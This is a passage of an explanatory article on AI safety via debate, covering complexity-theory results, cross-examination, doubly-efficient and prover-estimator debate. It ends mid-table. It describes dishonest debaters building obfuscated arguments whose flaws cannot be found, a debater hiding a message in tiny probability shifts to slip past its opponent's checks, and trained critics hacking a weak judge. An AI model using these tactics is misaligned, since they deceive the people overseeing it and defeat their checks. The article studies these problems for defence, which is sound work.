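A fast judge working alone can answer the questions in a class called P. With one untrusted helper, the judge can also answer questions in NP, where a "yes" has a proof the judge can check quickly. The judge may be unable to solve a huge sudoku, for example, but can check a completed grid. Irving and colleagues compared P to training a model on correct answers and NP to training it on ratings of its own answers. A lone helper is less useful when a puzzle has no solution, because there may be no short proof of that.

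Two larger classes matter for debate. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Even 100 bits of memory have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so a program with little memory can run for a very long time. NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time, contains the questions for which a "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that can be checked in exponential time. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE.

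Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE before a polynomial-time judge. A board game shows why. To say that Black can win a Go position within a fixed number of moves is to say that Black has a move such that, for every reply by White, Black has another move, and so on, until the score favours Black. According to a standard textbook theorem, every PSPACE question *q* has an equivalent of this form:

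∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and H is a fast program that checks the finished sequence. Alice, who argues for "yes", chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, and Bob chooses the rest. Alice can win whatever Bob chooses if the statement is true, and Bob can win whatever Alice chooses if it is false. The judge runs H once, on the sequence they chose, without checking any other possible sequence.

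One way to play such a game is to halve the problem recursively, as in Irving and colleagues' example of counting the primes up to 2ⁿ. For *n* = 100, the best algorithm they cited needs about 2⁵⁰ steps, or a million billion. In the debate, Alice states the count for a range and for half of it, Bob picks the half where her count is wrong, and they repeat this 100 times. The judge only adds, subtracts and checks whether one number is prime at the end.

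Debate of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. As Barnes and colleagues noted, a program could find the winner by trying every possible debate, one at a time. This might take exponential time, but the program needs only enough memory for one transcript, and a transcript is no longer than the judge can read.

The theorem depends on optimal play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) pointed out that debate reaches a smaller class when counting only problems that a person limited to polynomial time can verify. Irving and colleagues did not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They offered the theorem as an analogy to show that the judge's weakness need not limit debate.

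### States too large to describe

In a PSPACE computation, every state is short enough for a debater to write down for the judge. But a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps may use about 2ⁿ bits of memory, and then no debater can write out the midpoint state exactly. Suppose a state has a million bits and the judge can read a description of 1,000 bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible states but only 2^1,000 descriptions, so on average each description fits 2^999,000 states. This is the formal version of the ambiguity in "the iceberg".

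Barnes and colleagues explained why the difficulty begins only after the first halving. At first, both ends of the computation are fixed, because the question sets the starting state and the dishonest debater has claimed a specific final state. If the machine's steps can be run backwards, exactly one midpoint follows from the start and exactly one leads to the claimed end. The claimed end is wrong, so these midpoints differ in at least one bit. The honest debater asks for the value of such a bit, and the answer shows which half to dispute.

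After the disputed stretch is halved again, at least one of its ends is a state that the dishonest debater has only described. Exponentially many midpoints may then fit each half, so the honest debater cannot tell from any single bit which half to dispute, and would need more questions than a debate of polynomial length allows.

### How isolated copies raise the limit to NEXP

Cross-examination solves this problem by letting a debater commit to an object too large to write down. For example, a hypothetical university has 2⁴⁰ exams, and a short program checks whether two given exams clash because a student takes both. The question is whether three time slots are enough. A valid timetable would prove they are, but it would have about a trillion entries.

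Suppose three slots are not enough, but Alice argues that they are. In an ordinary debate, Bob asks her which slot exam 17 is in, and then asks the same about exam 942, which clashes with it. Alice remembers putting exam 17 in the morning, so she puts exam 942 in the afternoon. She can often keep improvising like this for the whole debate, even though no complete timetable would work.

Under cross-examination, Bob puts each question to a different copy of Alice. The copy that hears about exam 942 does not know that he also asked about exam 17, so it cannot adjust its answer. If all the copies answer from one timetable, that timetable must contain a clash. Bob shows the judge the two clashing answers, and the judge runs the short program once to confirm them.

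Bob can still catch Alice if she answers at random. Her most common answers for each exam form a timetable, which must also contain a clash. Since there are three slots, the most common answer for an exam comes up at least a third of the time. Each time Bob asks about the clashing pair, he therefore has at least a 1 in 9 chance of getting both clashing answers. His chance of getting both at least once in 40 attempts is above 99%. An honest Alice, whose claim is true, avoids contradictions by having every copy use the first valid timetable in alphabetical order.

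The same reasoning applies to a computation with huge states. Barnes and colleagues required only that the copies give one particular value for each bit more than half the time. Together, these values form a complete record of the computation, which the honest debater can halve as before to find a faulty step. If the dishonest debater then changes one of that step's bits, the honest debater asks ten copies for that bit, and the chance that at least one contradicts the new value is above 99.9%.

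*Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) lists plain debate as reaching PSPACE and debate with cross-examination as reaching NEXP. Market making, a related training method, falls between them at EXP, the class of questions a program can answer in exponential time without being given a proof.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the timetable example, the number of possible timetables has more than 500 billion digits, and an honest Alice may have to search them all to find the first valid one. Bob has to know what her copies would say about a trillion exams and find the clash.

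### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues limited the honest debater to roughly the work the computation itself takes, while still allowing the dishonest debater unlimited computing power. They called the result doubly-efficient debate because the honest debater works in polynomial time and the judge does much less. Some steps of the computation may need human judgement, such as deciding whether a contract clause is clear. The theory treats a person as a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can write as a program.

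Their definition of cross-examination also lets the judge read only selected parts of the transcript. The simplest protocol needs nothing more than this selective reading:

1. Alice writes out the entire computation.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong and the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks that step, asking a person if the step calls for human judgement. If the step is right, Alice wins. If not, Bob does.

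If Alice is honest, Bob has no wrong step to name. If her final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it without any special insight into her strategy by running the computation himself and comparing his steps with hers.

Theorem 5.3 of the paper covers a computation of *T* steps whose questions to people are at most *l* bits long. Each honest debater does on the order of *T* log *T* work, the judge does on the order of *l* log *T*, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. The logarithm appears because naming one of *T* steps takes about log *T* bits, or about 20 bits for a million steps. The table compares this with the paper's result for recursion without cross-examination. In the table, *S* is the amount of memory the computation uses, and the last row ignores constant factors.

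| | Recursion alone | With cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's work | *T* log *T* | *T* log *T* |
| Judge's work | *S* log *T* | *l* log *T* |
| Human judgements | Constant | Constant |
| Judge's work if *T* and *S* are a million and *l* is 1,000 | About 20 million | About 20,000 |

The judge does less work here because it checks only the entries relevant to one step, whereas recursion requires checking whole midpoints. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to cases where Alice must first find a solution, such as a draft contract, and then argue for it. Human raters would see a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

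Like the proposal to write out both sides' full arguments before a debate, this protocol covers only problems whose complete argument a debater can write and a person could, with enough time, check from beginning to end. Isolated copies could replace an exponentially long transcript, since asking a copy for one entry has the same effect as looking it up, but the honest debater would then need exponential computing power again.

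An opponent also makes up for the lack of a program for human judgement. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But this theorem and similar single-prover results can fail when the computation consults a black box, such as a human judge. In debate, the opponent, Bob, points to the disputed human judgement, and the judge asks a person about it.

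During training, the debaters predict human answers from what they have already learned, so people only have to answer the judge's questions. When the system is in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run the debate, but without human input, and would trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. Irving and colleagues had suggested that developers could skip the debate at that stage. The newer scheme requires the debaters to predict human judgements very accurately, and it requires those judgements to be right. Whether the guarantee could hold with a judge who is consistently wrong about some questions remains open.

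### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) applies the same technique to the judge's own reasoning. After the usual debate, Alice writes out every step by which the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob names one faulty step. The judge then checks only that step, instead of reading the debate and working out the verdict.

They described the judge's procedure as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. If the circuit has *m* gates, the judge needs to read only log₂ *m* + 3 bits. Bob uses log₂ *m* bits to direct the judge to one gate, and the other three are that gate's two inputs and its output. A million gates require 23 bits, and a trillion require 43.

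The number of bits the judge must read therefore grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. In the paper's example, the judge reads around 20 bits for a question of a million bits. That is close to the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit, though a more complicated judging procedure can take a few times as many. Choosing at random which bits to read does not help much, since the judge still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits for a question of *n* bits.

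The debaters are again unlimited, and they need an exact description of how the judge decides, but nobody can write out a person's judgement as a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters and opaque judges, such as large language models, among the open problems. Nobody has yet shown that debates between real models follow the logarithmic rule.

### When human judgements are uncertain

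People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allowed each human judgement to come out "yes" with some probability. Alice can no longer write out a single correct computation, because running it twice may give different results. The debaters instead go through the computation one bit at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. Alice asks an isolated copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks an isolated copy of Alice for another. They add the two and drop any whole number from the sum.
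3. If the result is no greater than Alice's stated probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks her probability is wrong. The judge then collects repeated human answers to that one question and compares the proportion of "yes" answers with her figure.

For example, if Alice says 0.75 and the random numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43, which becomes 0.43, so the bit is 1. Neither copy sees the other's number. If either copy chooses at random, the result is random too, so neither side can steer the computation through the draw. If Bob never objects, the last bit is the verdict.

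The paper illustrates this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who find it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

Errors in Alice's probabilities that are each too small for anyone to notice may still add up and change the final answer. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be stable, or *K*-Lipschitz. This means that shifting the probability of every human judgement by at most some amount shifts the probability of the final answer by at most *K* times that amount.

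Suppose a computation answers "yes" only if 1,000 separate judgements all come out "yes". If each judgement has a 99.9% chance of coming out "yes", the computation has about a 37% chance of answering "yes". If each has a 99.8% chance, that falls to about 14%. A shift of 0.1 percentage points in each judgement moves the result by about 23 points, so *K* is at least 230. A computation that picks one of the 1,000 judgements at random and repeats it has a *K* of about 1, because its result moves only as much as the judgements do.

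For a *K*-Lipschitz computation, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise this to about 98%. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with the length of the computation, *T*, so the protocol saves work only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*.

A constant number of human answers can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, when *K* = 1, the judge has to estimate a probability closely enough to detect an error of about 0.2 percentage points, which takes about 20 million human answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem by computer, with different constants. The proof shows how the number of answers grows, but running the protocol with people would require reducing that number substantially.

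### A game that may never settle

A theorem about optimal play is less useful for training if the game has no stable strategy. Barnes and colleagues suspected that their version of cross-examination has none, because a dishonest debater's copies have to agree on an answer that the opponent, another copy of the same model, cannot predict.

They compared this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. All four players are copies of each other, teammates lose unless they choose the same move, and they cannot coordinate in secret. If a team always plays rock, its opponents know this and play paper. If teammates choose at random, they match only a third of the time, and a team that always plays rock against them would win seven games in nine, draw one and lose one. But always playing rock loses to paper, so the cycle starts again.

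No other mixture of moves solves the problem. Unless teammates always choose the same move, they sometimes lose by failing to match, and the opposing team can find a move that beats them more often than not. If they do, they are predictable. If the four players could only change strategy one at a time, one equilibrium would be for everyone to choose at random, since no single player would gain by switching. But training changes all the copies of a model together, so it would not necessarily stay there. Barnes and colleagues worried that training might produce strange or unstable behaviour.

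Doubly-efficient debate largely avoids this difficulty. In the timetable example, Bob has to know which timetable Alice's copies are using before he can choose his questions. When Alice writes out the whole computation, he can use the same strategy against every opponent by running the computation and naming a step that differs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest debater has such a strategy and that its expected reward is always higher than the dishonest debater's, although training may still fail to find it.

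AISI lists a related problem as open. Its newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, gives up counterarguments to avoid arguments with hidden flaws. AISI has asked whether researchers can restore counterarguments and cross-examination without losing that protection.

### Winning truthfully with a hidden purpose

A debater that wins with accurate statements may still be able to choose which ones to make. Holland, Zhu and Xue, in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied how a debater could use this freedom to tell the judge something unrelated to the verdict. In their example, a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe can choose evidence that proves it and also suggests that the owner neglected maintenance, which the judge did not ask about.

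They analysed this in the protocol for uncertain human judgements. Alice has one hidden bit to convey. She estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if the bit is 1 and subtracts Δ if it is 0. Bob's own estimates are also slightly off, so he objects only to errors above a certain size.

The parameter *d*, which is 150 times *K*, sets the protocol's tolerance for error. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), the chance that Alice wins stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation answers "yes". Larger shifts convey information faster but make Bob more likely to object. The information that reaches the judge grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until little is left to reveal. The proof assumes that every step has a probability between 1% and 99% and that the judge does not already know the hidden bit.

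The permitted shifts are tiny. For *K* = 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, so Δ²*T* does not reach 1 until the debate has lasted about 5.8 million steps. The leak therefore matters mainly for very long computations, at least when it occurs through small changes to probabilities. A debater arguing in ordinary language could convey far more by choosing one piece of evidence over another, but the theorem does not measure that.

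To fix this, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a pattern of small errors. The judge averages the signed differences between Alice's probabilities and human judgements over the last *W* steps, so random errors mostly cancel out but a constant shift remains. If Δ is at least 1/(*d*√*W*), a debater who keeps shifting its reports wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time.

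The window has to cover 256 steps to catch a shift of 1/(16*d*). Catching one a tenth as large takes 25,600 steps, and the judge has to compare human judgements with Alice's figures at every step. A window long enough to catch very small shifts could use up most of the human time the protocol was meant to save.

The check also catches only shifts that stay in the same direction. Alice could add Δ on odd steps and subtract it on even ones if the hidden bit is 1, and do the reverse if it is 0. Her errors would then average out to almost nothing, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the bit. Holland and colleagues present their check as a defence against the strategy they studied and do not claim that it keeps other information out of the transcript.

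## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Recursion and cross-examination can expose a false claim only if the honest debater knows which claim to attack. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose error neither side can find. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. It treats obfuscated arguments as the main reason a debate might reach a different verdict than working through the whole argument would.

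### What makes an argument obfuscated

An obfuscated argument has a conclusion that both debaters know is false. A few of its steps are wrong, but it has so many steps that a simple search is unlikely to find them. Neither debater knows which steps are wrong, so the honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano compare this with a long honest argument that would also fail if it contained a few errors. The dishonest debater can claim that the honest argument contains an error but say that it cannot find it. The judge then cannot tell the two cases apart unless the honest debater can show that its opponent would have found any error that existed.

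Recursion was designed to catch lies that the honest debater can locate, such as the mistake at step 700 of the 1,024-step computation. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can locate the flaw, even if every word is clear. Obfuscation therefore differs from ambiguity, where the dishonest debater moves the error by changing what its words mean. Length alone isn't the problem, because recursion can handle very long arguments if the honest debater can tell which half is wrong.

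A debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it fails. For example, suppose a ball on a string slides over smooth ice while the string winds round a pole. The string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion, so it does no work and the ball's speed stays the same. A dishonest debater who says the ball speeds up would be unwise to list its speed at successive moments, because the honest debater could point to the first wrong figure. But the dishonest debater could instead make dozens of claims about the forces on the string and the pole. The honest debater would know from the energy calculation that something in the argument is wrong, but would have to work through the forces to find it.

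According to Barnes and Christiano, expert knowledge often has this form. An expert's concepts lead to the answer in a few steps, but an argument that a layperson could check is much longer and has a different structure.

### Why recursion and cross-examination fail

In each round of recursion, the honest debater has to choose which part of the argument to pursue. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that the debater can do no better than guess at random when the argument is obfuscated. Letting debaters give up points to choose the next subject doesn't help. If each choice takes one point and exposing a false leaf earns 20, a debater who guesses between two halves in each of ten rounds gives up ten points for an expected reward of about 0.02.

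*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to the work on doubly-efficient debate, describes how a debater can hide a flaw from its opponent by lying about its heuristics. An AI system may have quick heuristics for questions that a person could check only through a much longer chain of steps. Say an argument has 1,000 heuristic steps, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that a person can check. The opponent picks one heuristic step and the debater expands only that one, so recursion should need only 2,000 steps instead of a million. This works if the opponent's heuristics reveal which step is wrong. But when the heuristics give no answer, a dishonest debater can pretend that they gave one. If exactly one of its 1,000 invented answers is false, the opponent has to check all the expansions, and recursion saves no work.

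Cross-examination catches debaters whose copies contradict each other, but here the copies can agree without knowing what the others were asked, because each can say that every step is true. If the honest debater asks which step is false, even a truthful copy can only reply that it does not know. Sharing activations would let the honest debater predict its opponent's answers, but the shared computation doesn't contain the location of the error either.

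### Splitting a false claim ten times

Barnes and Christiano showed with formal logic how little a debater needs to know to hide an error this way. In logic, "if B, then X" is false only when B is true and X is false. To defend a claim X, the dishonest debater picks a proposition B that both sides think is 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. If B is true, then X is true.
2. If claim 1 is true, then X is true.

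Together these imply X. The table shows when each is true.

| X | B | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True or false | True | True |
| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False |

When X is false, exactly one of the two parts is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. For example, let X be "2 + 2 = 5" and B be "the 10³⁰th decimal digit of pi is even". Anyone can see that one of the two parts must be false, but identifying it requires knowing whether that digit is even.

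Splitting a true claim produces no false parts, so the number of errors never grows. A simpler split, into "B" and "if B, then X", would add an error to the defence of a true claim whenever B was false. Barnes and Christiano use the simpler split only once, at the top, where the claim is known to be false.

Ten levels of splitting produce 1,024 leaves, one of which is false. The dishonest debater needs to prepare only ten uncertain propositions, one for each split along the path the debate takes, rather than the whole tree. An honest debater choosing at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf, and with 20 levels the chance falls to about one in a million.

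If a judge initially thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or obfuscated, checking one leaf and finding it true raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to only 50.02%.

No honest debater would use the digits of pi to argue about arithmetic, and a judge could not decide a leaf claim about those digits anyway. Factoring provides an example with leaf claims that a judge can check.

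### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, published as a challenge, that is the product of two large secret primes. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but no publicly known method can factor it in a practical amount of time. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors.

The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has prime factors, because a primality test shows that the number is composite. It supports the test with a proof in two parts, a lemma and an argument that the lemma makes the test reliable. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factors. It picks a number X such that a factor seems as likely to lie below X as above it, then claims that there is none below X and none above X.

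The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. If it could reliably tell which one to attack at each step as the ranges shrank, it could factor the number. Each prime has about 1,024 binary digits, so narrowing the range to one of the primes takes roughly 1,000 halvings. A debater who chose at random would succeed less than once in 10³⁰⁰ debates. The judge could check the final range by division and would almost always find no factor in it.

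The dishonest debater can likewise say that the primality proof contains a mistake in an unknown place. In both cases the judge ends up with one small claim that one side calls true and the other calls very probably true.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, it probably has none, whereas failing to find factors proves nothing. Barnes also told Filan that the proof would not be very long, so the judge might be able to check all of it. The researchers worried more about arguments without such an obvious difference, and noted that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

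### A count that is wrong in both halves

The error in a false total can also be spread across all its parts. We can illustrate this by adding numbers to Barnes's example of a rule of thumb that worked throughout training. In this version, the rule worked on 900,000 of a million training cases, and both debaters remember the 90% success rate but none of the individual cases. The dishonest debater claims 92%, with 460,000 successes in each half of the data.

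If the successes are spread evenly, the dishonest debater overstates each half by 10,000, so the honest debater can challenge either one. After ten halvings, the dispute covers about 977 cases. The dishonest debater claims 899 successes among them, and the honest debater estimates 879. If the judge can count the successes, and they fell at random, the honest estimate will be closer about 85% of the time, so repeating the debate a few times would settle the question.

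A smaller lie is much safer for the dishonest debater. If they claim 90.1%, the two estimates for the last 977 cases differ by about one success. Chance variation is far larger, so the honest estimate will be closer only about 52% of the time. The same happens with a larger lie if the cases require human judgement and the judge's own error rate is a few per cent. An evenly spread error escapes detection because each share of it is too small to measure, even though both debaters know it is there. In an obfuscated argument, by contrast, the judge could easily recognise the error but never sees it.

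### The physics debates of 2020

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best strategy in a debate may take too much computation to find. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating in ordinary language could often put their opponents in this position. They published argument trees for three physics problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could have done the same for every physics question they had studied.

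Each tree begins with the question and the dishonest answer. Below them are subquestions whose dishonest answers should together imply the answer above, and each of those has its own subquestions. The tree has a flaw wherever a set of answers fails to support the answer above it, or a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easier way to find the flaw than to examine every question in the tree. At the early branches, they could not tell which half contained the flaw.

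Their recipe for building these trees adapts the logical construction to ordinary arguments:

1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that assuming the subclaim would really help your case, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
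4. Defend those claims in the same way, and repeat.

In the end, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough useful false assumptions to support the false answer easily.

The first step is the hard one because the recipe needs subclaims that the experts themselves cannot quickly judge, and a new one at every level. For the ball on the ice, a dishonest debater might claim that the ball's angular momentum about the centre of the pole stays constant, which sounds plausible and would imply that the ball speeds up. But a competent opponent would immediately see that the angular momentum changes, because the string leaves the pole at its surface and so pulls slightly off-centre.

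The partial honest arguments described earlier were no tidier than these dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote over 20 claims for an argument about a problem with three icebergs, but finished only one branch. They thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge ruled on one particular claim, and would have to reorganise that part around all the forces on the iceberg.

The small disagreements at the leaves of these honest arguments matter because they compound. If a dishonest debater says each of 30 necessary claims is only 96% likely to be true, and treats them as independent, the chance that all 30 are true is 29%. The judge hears about only one claim and has to decide whether it is 96% likely or nearly certain, so siding with the honest debater often required at least 99% confidence. Even that may not be enough, since 30 independent claims at 99% have only a 74% chance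 of all being true.

The evidence that these arguments work is thin. Barnes and colleagues tested their rules mostly on themselves rather than on outside debaters and judges. One commenter noticed that the honest debater in the ball problem assigned probabilities that cast equal doubt on every part, as if it knew only that the conclusion was false. The commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw. The respondent answered "Not systematically" and added that models might be able to use this strategy even if people are not naturally good at it.

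Barnes was equally cautious when she spoke to Filan in 2021. She said the team had made a number of these arguments and judged that a debater could become good at producing them with practice. They had not firmly established this, and she didn't think other people should necessarily believe it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes the stronger claim that obfuscation emerged naturally in this work and that debates will probably tend towards it in some settings. The human debates make that plausible, but they did not involve training a model. Barnes and Christiano also found it harder to tell how much the tactic helped in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater had easier tricks.

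### Calling the argument suspicious

If the honest debater cannot find the error, it could try to make the argument itself the subject of the debate, by claiming that its opponent deliberately built an argument in which nobody could find a mistake. A commenter on the 2020 update suggested this, and the person who replied agreed that it was the obvious next step.

A debater that objects to an argument without being able to find its flaw would need to give a reason that the judge could check. One possible sign of a flaw is that the argument does not match how the opponent reached its belief. But honest debaters also have to write arguments that differ from their own reasoning, because the judge does not share their shortcuts. Another possible sign is that the argument is long and needs every step to be true, but many honest arguments are like this too.

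An expert may notice a subtler sign of trouble, such as an argument that avoids the usual approach. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might find it fishy if someone avoided an energy argument, since those are usually simpler. In quantum physics, she would have no idea which approaches were reasonable. A judge who doesn't know mechanics has the same problem in a mechanics debate. The expert's suspicion comes from having solved many similar problems, and debate is poorly suited to checking that kind of knowledge.

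Either debater can also make this accusation, so if judges accepted it easily, a dishonest debater could defeat any long honest argument by calling it suspicious. Developers could instead tell judges to reject every argument that might be obfuscated, as Barnes acknowledged in a 2025 discussion. This would keep dishonest debaters from winning with such arguments, but honest debaters would lose whenever the truth had no simpler defence.

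### What debaters with limited computing power can certify

The theorems showing that debate can reach PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination, assume that debaters can find any error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time and may be unable to find errors, judges can trust only conclusions in the much smaller class MA.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power but may lie. He writes one proof of polynomial length, and Arthur, a fast judge who can make random choices, checks it. A yes-or-no question belongs to MA if, whenever the answer is "yes", Merlin has a proof that Arthur accepts at least two-thirds of the time, and whenever the answer is "no", Arthur accepts any proof at most one-third of the time. Repeating the check makes mistakes as rare as Arthur likes. MA is like NP, except that Arthur can check a proof by sampling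 and may occasionally be wrong.

For debate, this means an argument can be trusted if it is short enough to check completely, or if its conclusion could be false only if many of its steps are wrong. If a false conclusion requires at least 10% of the steps to be wrong, checking 44 random steps finds an error 99% of the time. If one wrong step among 1,024 is enough to make the conclusion false, the same confidence takes 1,014 checks. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that anyone who can make that many checks does not need an elaborate debate. Both sides could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate human judgement could look for flaws. Such arguments might still be far too long for a person to read, but they would have to be small relative to the computation used in training.

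*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes more precisely how many samples an opponent needs. In its example, a claim is true if most of the published papers in a field support it, and a debater says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, the debater must have misreported at least one-sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those listed as supportive. Checking ten of the listed papers at random exposes the lie about 94% of the time. If the debater instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, misreporting a single paper is enough to change the majority, and an opponent with no other clue has to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

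Li and colleagues measure this fragility with a number, ρ, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. When a claim is repeatedly divided into parts, through *d* levels, finding a flawed part requires on the order of ρ*ᵈ* human judgements, or predictions of them. With five levels, that is about 1,000 in the first case and over 300 million in the second. If every division produces two parts that must both be true, ρ is 2, so ten levels require about 1,024 judgements, as many as there are parts at the lowest level.

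They proved that no protocol can do better if the best available way of dividing the claim has this ρ at every level and the protocol treats human judgement as a black box, as all earlier theory of debate does. A protocol that used some knowledge of how people judge related questions might do better.

### How often such arguments arise

Obfuscated arguments may be rare. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* observed that such arguments have to spread the chance of an error over many leaves of the argument tree, which is easy with prime factors but may be hard with most subjects. For example, if a model has learned to translate a language from untranslated text alone, a lie about a sentence's meaning might soon contradict another of the model's statements.

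The reply was that weaker versions are probably common. A debater asked for the best solution to some task can give the best one it has found while knowing that further work might turn up a better one. An opponent with more computing time can usually win such a debate, so developers could detect the problem by changing which side gets more time. Factoring is different because a partial search reveals almost nothing.

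By June 2025, Barnes had become less sure of her recipe, as she explained in a comment on the new protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She thought it plausible that the recipe fails for many claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The honest debaters in her experiments may also have used the wrong tactics, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence than with one long chain.

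Later experiments have done little to settle the question. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their human debates, but those debates were about short stories, and an honest debater who has read the story can usually quote the passage that matters. They left harder questions to future work. In the June 2025 discussion, Irving said the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and his group hoped to build datasets designed to reveal it.

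No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often debaters make arguments whose flaw neither side can find. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with about a billion parameters on a protocol designed to resist obfuscation, using questions about long passages. They measured only how accurate the models' probabilities were and what rewards the models earned. *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) trained larger models on competition mathematics and found a cruder failure, in which critics learned to condemn correct solutions in strong language and a weak judge believed them.

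In the same 2025 discussion, Jacob Pfau suggested a dataset in which debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses some other theorem, while the judge would not see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that was also correct. The honest debater would then have no false step to point to and would have to argue from what mathematicians find natural. The commenter in 2020 had asked about a simpler experiment, in which physicists who had not written the argument trees would look for the flaws, and researchers would record how many they found and how long it took.

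## Protocols built to withstand hidden flaws

An honest debater who cannot find the flaw in an argument may still be able to estimate how likely each part is to be false. The older recursive rules give no credit for this because they require the debater to choose one part to attack. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the opponent estimates these probabilities and the debater defending the answer must point out an error in them. If neither debater can locate the flaw, the defender cannot reliably identify such an error.

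### Probabilities instead of accusations

The prover, Alice, defends an answer and splits it into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives only probabilities. The current rules date from a July 2026 revision that corrected an error in the original main theorem.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
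3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A computer works out what Bob's new probabilities imply for the claim and compares this with his earlier figure. If there is a gap in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to it. If the gap is in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round and keeps the probability Bob gave it.
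6. At the last level, Alice again says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the judge decides whether the claim is true. Alice gains or loses the difference between Bob's figure and the verdict, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice can also earn a small opening reward, and she is more likely to get it the more Bob's first probability favours her answer. This reward makes a truthful answer worth giving when Bob's probabilities are good.

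The last step borrows from cross-examination. The protocol asks Alice for the underlying evidence without showing her the rest of the debate, so she cannot adapt that evidence to the path the debate took.

### A false claim split in two

RSA-2048, whose prime factors neither debater can find, shows why Bob need not locate the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. If a number is not prime, it has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she picks a number X below the square root and makes two subclaims:

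- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- It has no prime factor between X and its square root.

Exactly one of these is false, and she has chosen X so that neither debater can tell which.

Bob runs a quick primality test and gives Alice's main claim a probability of 0%. He then gives each subclaim 50% and adds that exactly one of them is true. Since they cannot both be true, his figures still imply 0% for the main claim, and Alice gains nothing. If he had treated the subclaims as independent, she could have gained by saying that 0% was too low.

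Alice now picks the first subclaim and has to say which way Bob's 50% is wrong. If the judge can check this subclaim directly, her possible rewards are:

| Alice says 50% is | Subclaim is true | Subclaim is false | Average |
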